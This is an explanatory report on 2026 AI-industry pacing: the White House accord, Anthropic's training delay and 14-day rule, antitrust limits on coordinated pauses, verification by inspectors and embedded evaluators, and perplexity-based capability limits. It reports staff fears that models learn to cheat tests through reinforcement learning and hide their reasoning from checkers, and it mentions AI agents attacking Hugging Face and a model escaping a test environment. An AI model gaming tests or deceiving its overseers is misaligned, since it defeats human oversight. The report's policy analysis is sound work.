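On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

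The accord brought Meta and xAI into an agreement with the two companies that had paused, and it includes outside auditors, which the chemical industry's programme lacked in its first decade. However, none of these measures limits how capable a model may become or how fast, so a company with excellent controls can still train its next model as quickly as before. OpenAI resumed training two days after signing, and nothing reported about the accord ruled that out.

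At the end of November, an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and "no real enforcement". The companies' own decisions were still the only limit on frontier training in the United States.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced the longest of these delays on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, and said it would wait longer if this work wasn't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News.

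OpenAI's pauses had followed incidents, but Anthropic said it had decided on this delay independently of any incident, according to InfoCom. If so, it is the best example so far of a frontier company slowing down before something forced it to, although the summer's incidents must have affected how its staff saw the risks.

Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimate that the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. Over six weeks, about a third of that time, task length grows by a factor of about 1.26 (2^(1/3)). So if a model could do 16-hour tasks after a six-week delay, it would have been able to do tasks of about 20 hours on the same date without the delay.

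That assumes all progress stops, but Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. If half the progress came from work that carried on, the factor would be only about 1.13. The same calculation works for other delays:

| Length of delay | Factor if all progress stops | Factor if half continues |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September) | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Two weeks (OpenAI, August) | 1.08 | 1.04 |
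| Six weeks (Anthropic) | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| One year | 8 | 2.8 |

The last row is included because Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year, and the frontier as a whole would slow by that much only if Anthropic's rivals matched those delays. The calculation leaves out any catching up afterwards, which would make the lasting effect smaller.

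Anthropic's staffing changes may outlast the delay. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, and it is moving more than a hundred others. These people no longer advance capabilities directly, and the effect continues after January unless Anthropic moves them back.

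Outsiders could not see that Anthropic had planned to begin in November, so they have only the company's word for how long the delay was. The cost is uncertain too. The essay about an imagined crisis at Anthropic includes a guess that a pause might cost the company $2 billion a day in market value, or $84 billion over six weeks, but that crisis was far more serious than a planned delay.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

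Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Staff can use the model for security and safety research during this time if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because human researchers get time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

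The older models can still do capabilities research during those 14 days, so the company loses only the new model's extra speed. Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and makes research 20% faster than the old model did. Without a wait, the company would do 108 days' worth of research at the old model's pace in those 90 days. With a 14-day wait, it would do 14 + 76 × 1.2, or about 105 days' worth, a loss of under 3%.

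The rule would matter more if each model sped up research more. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would reduce the total from 180 days' worth to 166, a loss of about 8%. A 75-day wait, in the middle of the range Amodei wants the law to require, would reduce it to 105, a loss of over 40%. The waiting period has little effect while AI gives researchers modest help, but would have a large effect if self-improvement accelerates sharply. For now, its main value may be getting staff used to examining a model before relying on it.

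Outsiders would also have trouble checking this rule, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training is complete, and because much research helps both capabilities and safety. For example, an engineer could use the new model to fix a training environment for safety reasons and also make the next model more capable.

### Resignations

Staff have mostly tried to influence their companies by arguing internally or leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let former staff keep their shares. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind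 asked AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.

By June 2025 Axios had counted at least ten people, several of them executives, who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025). Ten departures could not have slowed the industry's work much, and those who left gave up their say in their companies' decisions.

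Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 had much more effect on the public. He had spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so unlike most of the earlier critics, he was leaving capabilities work. am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026) reproduces the post in which he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". People viewed his warnings more than 150 million times, according to Exame. A day later, two researchers who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said they were concerned about the pace of development and asked companies to be more open.

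The company leaders agreed to slow down within days, but it is hard to say how much Coxon influenced that decision. Altman had already discussed pacing with White House officials in July, and OpenAI had paused training in August. Coxon's resignation probably affected when the leaders spoke and how many politicians listened more than it affected what the leaders believed.

The strongest staff action in the AI industry so far was aimed at reinstating a CEO, not at slowing development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within a week. The employees had a credible offer of jobs at Microsoft, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. They showed that employees who act together can overrule the people formally in charge.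 Employees who wanted to stop a training run would have the same power, but they would be acting against their financial interest.

### Staff who want training to stop

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Madison Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. Some thought researchers could still fix the problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

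Their main technical worries were that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher as saying that if companies made models smarter than people, the models would "be able to trick us successfully". If so, safety tests become less reliable as models improve, and a company's model could pass its checks without being safe.

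Some employees also feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. One idea under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports that second point, since the agents that carried it out ran on a model nobody outside OpenAI could use.

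The report relies on unnamed sources, and two dozen people can't show what share of several thousand employees agrees with them. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not deny the concerns, and Amodei confirmed six days later that Anthropic had delayed pretraining and pushed back its release schedule. Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to tell the public directly what they had seen.

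Nobody has reported a group of staff at either company refusing to work on a training run. The employees who wanted training to stop had argued for this to their managers and to a reporter, and the executives still decided whether to stop.

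## How an agreement to hold back could be checked and made lawful

In 2026 each company decided alone when to stop work and when to resume. To rely on a rival's promise to hold back, a company has to know when the promise applies and how a breach would be detected. The agreement also has to be legal, which is doubtful in the United States.

### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a five-step pause that begins when a model fails a test. Suppose company A has a new model that may be able to break into a bank's network without help.

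1. A, or an outside body, tests the model for dangerous capabilities.
2. The model fails, so A stops training it and postpones any similar training runs. A also stops releasing similar models, restricts access to those already on sale, and publishes no related research.
3. A notifies the other developers directly, by a public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor they share. They pause work on similar models too.
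4. A isolates the model, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. The developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

This pause starts only when somebody finds a danger and lasts until the safeguards are good enough, unlike the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find them.

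Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open, including what counts as failing and which models are "similar". They want a high bar for failing because a pause is disruptive, but a bar that is too high would let dangerous models through. If five developers each test ten models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time, a false alarm would stop the industry about once a year. Members also could not release open frontier models, because they could not withdraw them later.

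A company can also avoid failing by not testing properly. A loses less by being honest under the scheme than it would if it acted alone, since its rivals have to stop as well. But it still gives up sales and may have to withdraw a product.

The four versions of the scheme differ in what makes developers comply. With voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. With a pausing agreement, developers promise one another to pause under certain conditions. With a shared auditor, one organisation tests every developer's models, and each developer agrees to pause if any model fails. With a legal duty, the law requires the tests and the pause.

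### Why a pausing agreement could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means a court condemns them without asking about the reasons. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake fewer loaves, a court would normally treat their agreement this way. Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk thinks a coordinated pause could also be illegal *per se*, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

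Good intentions may not help even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

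Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and class actions that could make the company pay three times the damage.

Companies face little legal risk if they pause voluntarily without an agreement, and the most if they agree with each other to pause. Felstead thinks a shared auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement, because each company signs its own contract with the auditor. But one company's failed test would stop another company's work, much as a direct agreement would.

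The features of an agreement that would reassure a rival also make the legal problem worse. A company will trust a pause more if there is a written commitment, a duty to notify, inspections and a penalty for cheating. In court, the documents setting out these terms would prove that the competitors had an agreement and show exactly what it was.

Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, considers agreements to prevent a catastrophe lawful "ancillary restraints". An ancillary restraint limits competition but is a necessary part of a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed to develop safety procedures together and treated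 slower releases as a consequence. That approach would suit a company whose safeguards aren't ready, but it would not cover a plain agreement to train less capable models.

A shared safety standard can be illegal if it keeps companies from exceeding it. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies would have to leave each one free to be more careful than it requires.

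### Guidance, an exemption or a statute

The quickest remedy would be for the government to say which agreements it will tolerate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies began a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and closed it to comments in May without issuing any.

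Officials have since sent mixed signals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law allows some cooperation on safety and said any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the department was reportedly considering updated guidance. Companies can also ask the department in advance whether it would object to a specific plan.

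Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers could probably rely on similar reasoning to warn one another that a model had escaped its test environment. But according to Mondaq, the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Even with federal guidance, state attorneys general and private parties could still sue, because a federal agency can promise only that it won't take action itself.

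An exemption could offer more protection, but it is unpopular in Washington. In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in a personal capacity that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, which the companies had been doing for several weeks.

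The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A promise to do less research is also hard to present as a joint research project.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. But he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon, and it had not done so by the end of November. The voluntary agreements that insiders could most easily enforce are also the ones most likely to violate antitrust law, so even insiders who would rather police themselves have a reason to seek government help.

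### What inspectors would have to check

Anthropic named treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause, according to Scientific American. Inspectors can count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. But a company that stops a training run can save the unfinished model and resume months later, so inspectors would have to keep watching the company.

Inspectors would first have to know what the company's chips are doing. Alaga and Schuett note that developers should plan other projects for chips freed by stopping a run, so a data centre would look busy either way. Inspectors could begin by accounting for the chips. Suppose a company has a million chips and can show that 900,000 are serving customers or running approved research. The remaining 100,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 200,000, but if the run needs only 50,000, inspectors would have to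 look more closely.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check such an agreement. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model the chip was training. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how it had produced the snapshot, and inspectors could repeat part of the training to check. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 5% of a company's chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also wants governments to track chip sales.

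Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise than pretraining because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. Inspectors would need to see whether those answers went to users or back into training.

Internal use leaves even less trace outside the company. An agreement might let a company use a new model to test safeguards but not to improve the model's successor. The same staff and chips can do both, so inspectors would have to read the records of what employees asked the model to do. At Anthropic, where tens of thousands of agents work at once, inspectors could read only a sample of these records or rely on another AI system to pick out suspicious cases.

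In principle, inspectors can easily confirm that a company has moved staff and computing power to safety work. They can, for example, compare a list of transferred employees with what those people say they now work on. But a company can relabel a capabilities project as safety work, and many projects serve both purposes, so the reported share of computing power spent on safety is only as reliable as the rules for classifying projects.

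Alaga and Schuett would supplement the technical checks with information from people. A third party could interview employees, read documents and attend meetings, and employees could report a breach to a regulator or another trusted body. This is one of the better safeguards because a large secret training run needs many people, at least until automation reduces the number who have to know. Cheating also has to be detected quickly, or less patient companies won't keep the agreement.

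### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. He based the idea on the government examiners who work all year in the offices of the largest American banks, because a bank knows much more about its risks than anyone outside it. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and wanted them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

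The companies were more cautious in the negotiations that followed. Reuters reported in October that both had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. METR responded with a list of what it thought developers should allow, including private interviews with staff and openness about what reviewers could not see.

Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a removal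 is unjustified, it may say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research carried out the pilot review described earlier.

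Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The risk of leaks is a serious difficulty for any agreement between rivals. An auditor who works inside several companies can tell each of them that the others are keeping their promises without revealing how close anyone is to the next breakthrough, but each company has more to fear from a leak as the auditor takes on more of its rivals.

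A pacing agreement would need measurements like METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but secrecy weakened that estimate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that an OpenAI employee and a Google DeepMind employee were among those who doubted it, partly because Anthropic had removed so much of the evidence. They were speaking for themselves, but such a finding would have to convince people at rival companies.

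Six evaluators may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. His company sells security services, but the ratio of nearly 900 Anthropic employees to each evaluator supports his prediction.

Bank examiners also have more power than METR. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, and their agency can order it to change. Anthropic chose METR, which can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Legal power helps only if somebody uses it, though. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

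### A wait before a model helps build the next

Under Amodei's proposed law, a much more capable model could not help develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend this wait. Safety work would be exempt, as it is under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule.

The wait is meant to prevent runaway progress, in which each generation of models builds the next one faster. Suppose developers need 90 days to build the first generation, and each generation builds the next in half the time. The second generation arrives on day 135, the third around day 158, and in theory an unlimited number by day 180. In practice, chip shortages and slow experiments would slow progress much earlier. Now add a 75-day wait before each new generation may start work, and assume for simplicity that nobody makes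 progress during the wait. The second generation then arrives on day 210, the third around day 308 and the fourth around day 394. Generations stay at least 75 days apart, however fast the models can build their successors.

A company could get around such a rule in several ways. If the rule applies only to models that are 20% better on some scale, a company could release four models that are each 5% better than the last and never have to wait. If the waiting period starts when training ends, staff could use an unfinished version of the model beforehand. Under the safety exemption, they could have the new model write training material for a smaller one, then use the smaller one for capabilities research. Legislators could measure improvement over a whole year and extend the rule to unfinished models and any model trained on a restricted model's output. Inspectors would still have to decide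 which requests were really about safety.

*Iron Makes Iron*, a personal view by an OpenAI employee, objects to the aim of such limits. The author supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, but fears that concern about runaway self-improvement will turn into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also distinguishes between AI that helps researchers and AI that builds its successor alone. His wait would still restrict both, because it depends on the model's capability, not on how closely people supervise it. A rule about supervision would interfere less with ordinary research, but it would be harder for inspectors to check than a date.

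### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

A wait between models doesn't limit how capable any of them may be. Amodei would add capability thresholds set by a qualified agency, but he hasn't proposed values for them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks developers to agree on a capability limit based partly on perplexity and not to pass it until they reach a specified milestone in monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

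Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of *L* means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of *e*^(−*L*).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
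| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects important new abilities in the last range, but says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come with which score. A limit on the score could therefore stop developers before an unknown danger appears, while a test for hacking would detect only hacking. Developers can also predict the score, so they could know before starting a large run whether it would probably cross the limit. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company forecast the model's final loss, which is the same measure, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

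Perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which have been large. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

Comparing companies' scores is hard because they use different test texts and divide text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. If one model scores 0.80 on pieces averaging four bytes and another scores 0.95 on pieces averaging five, the second is better per byte, at 0.27 bits against 0.29, even though its raw score is worse. Microsoft avoided the problem by using OpenAI's test text and OpenAI's way of dividing it, and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 model. Other companies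 would need a text that none of them had trained on, and probably an outside body to keep it.

No one knows the best possible score either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor. As models approach it, progress must slow, but each small gain means more. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 covers 44% of the remaining distance if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if it is 0.30. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

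Companies can boast about a low perplexity today, but a binding limit would also give them a reason to seek a score that understates their model's ability. A company could leave out training data that resembles the test, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the saved computing power for reinforcement learning. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would catch some of this.

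Pachocki didn't suggest a value for the first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he also didn't say how developers would measure the monitoring milestone or who would verify that they had reached it. Anthropic may have had legal reasons not to publish comparable figures immediately. Mowshowitz explains that the company was in a restricted period until 14 December, following its share sale, and that investors could ask why the figures weren't in its prospectus.
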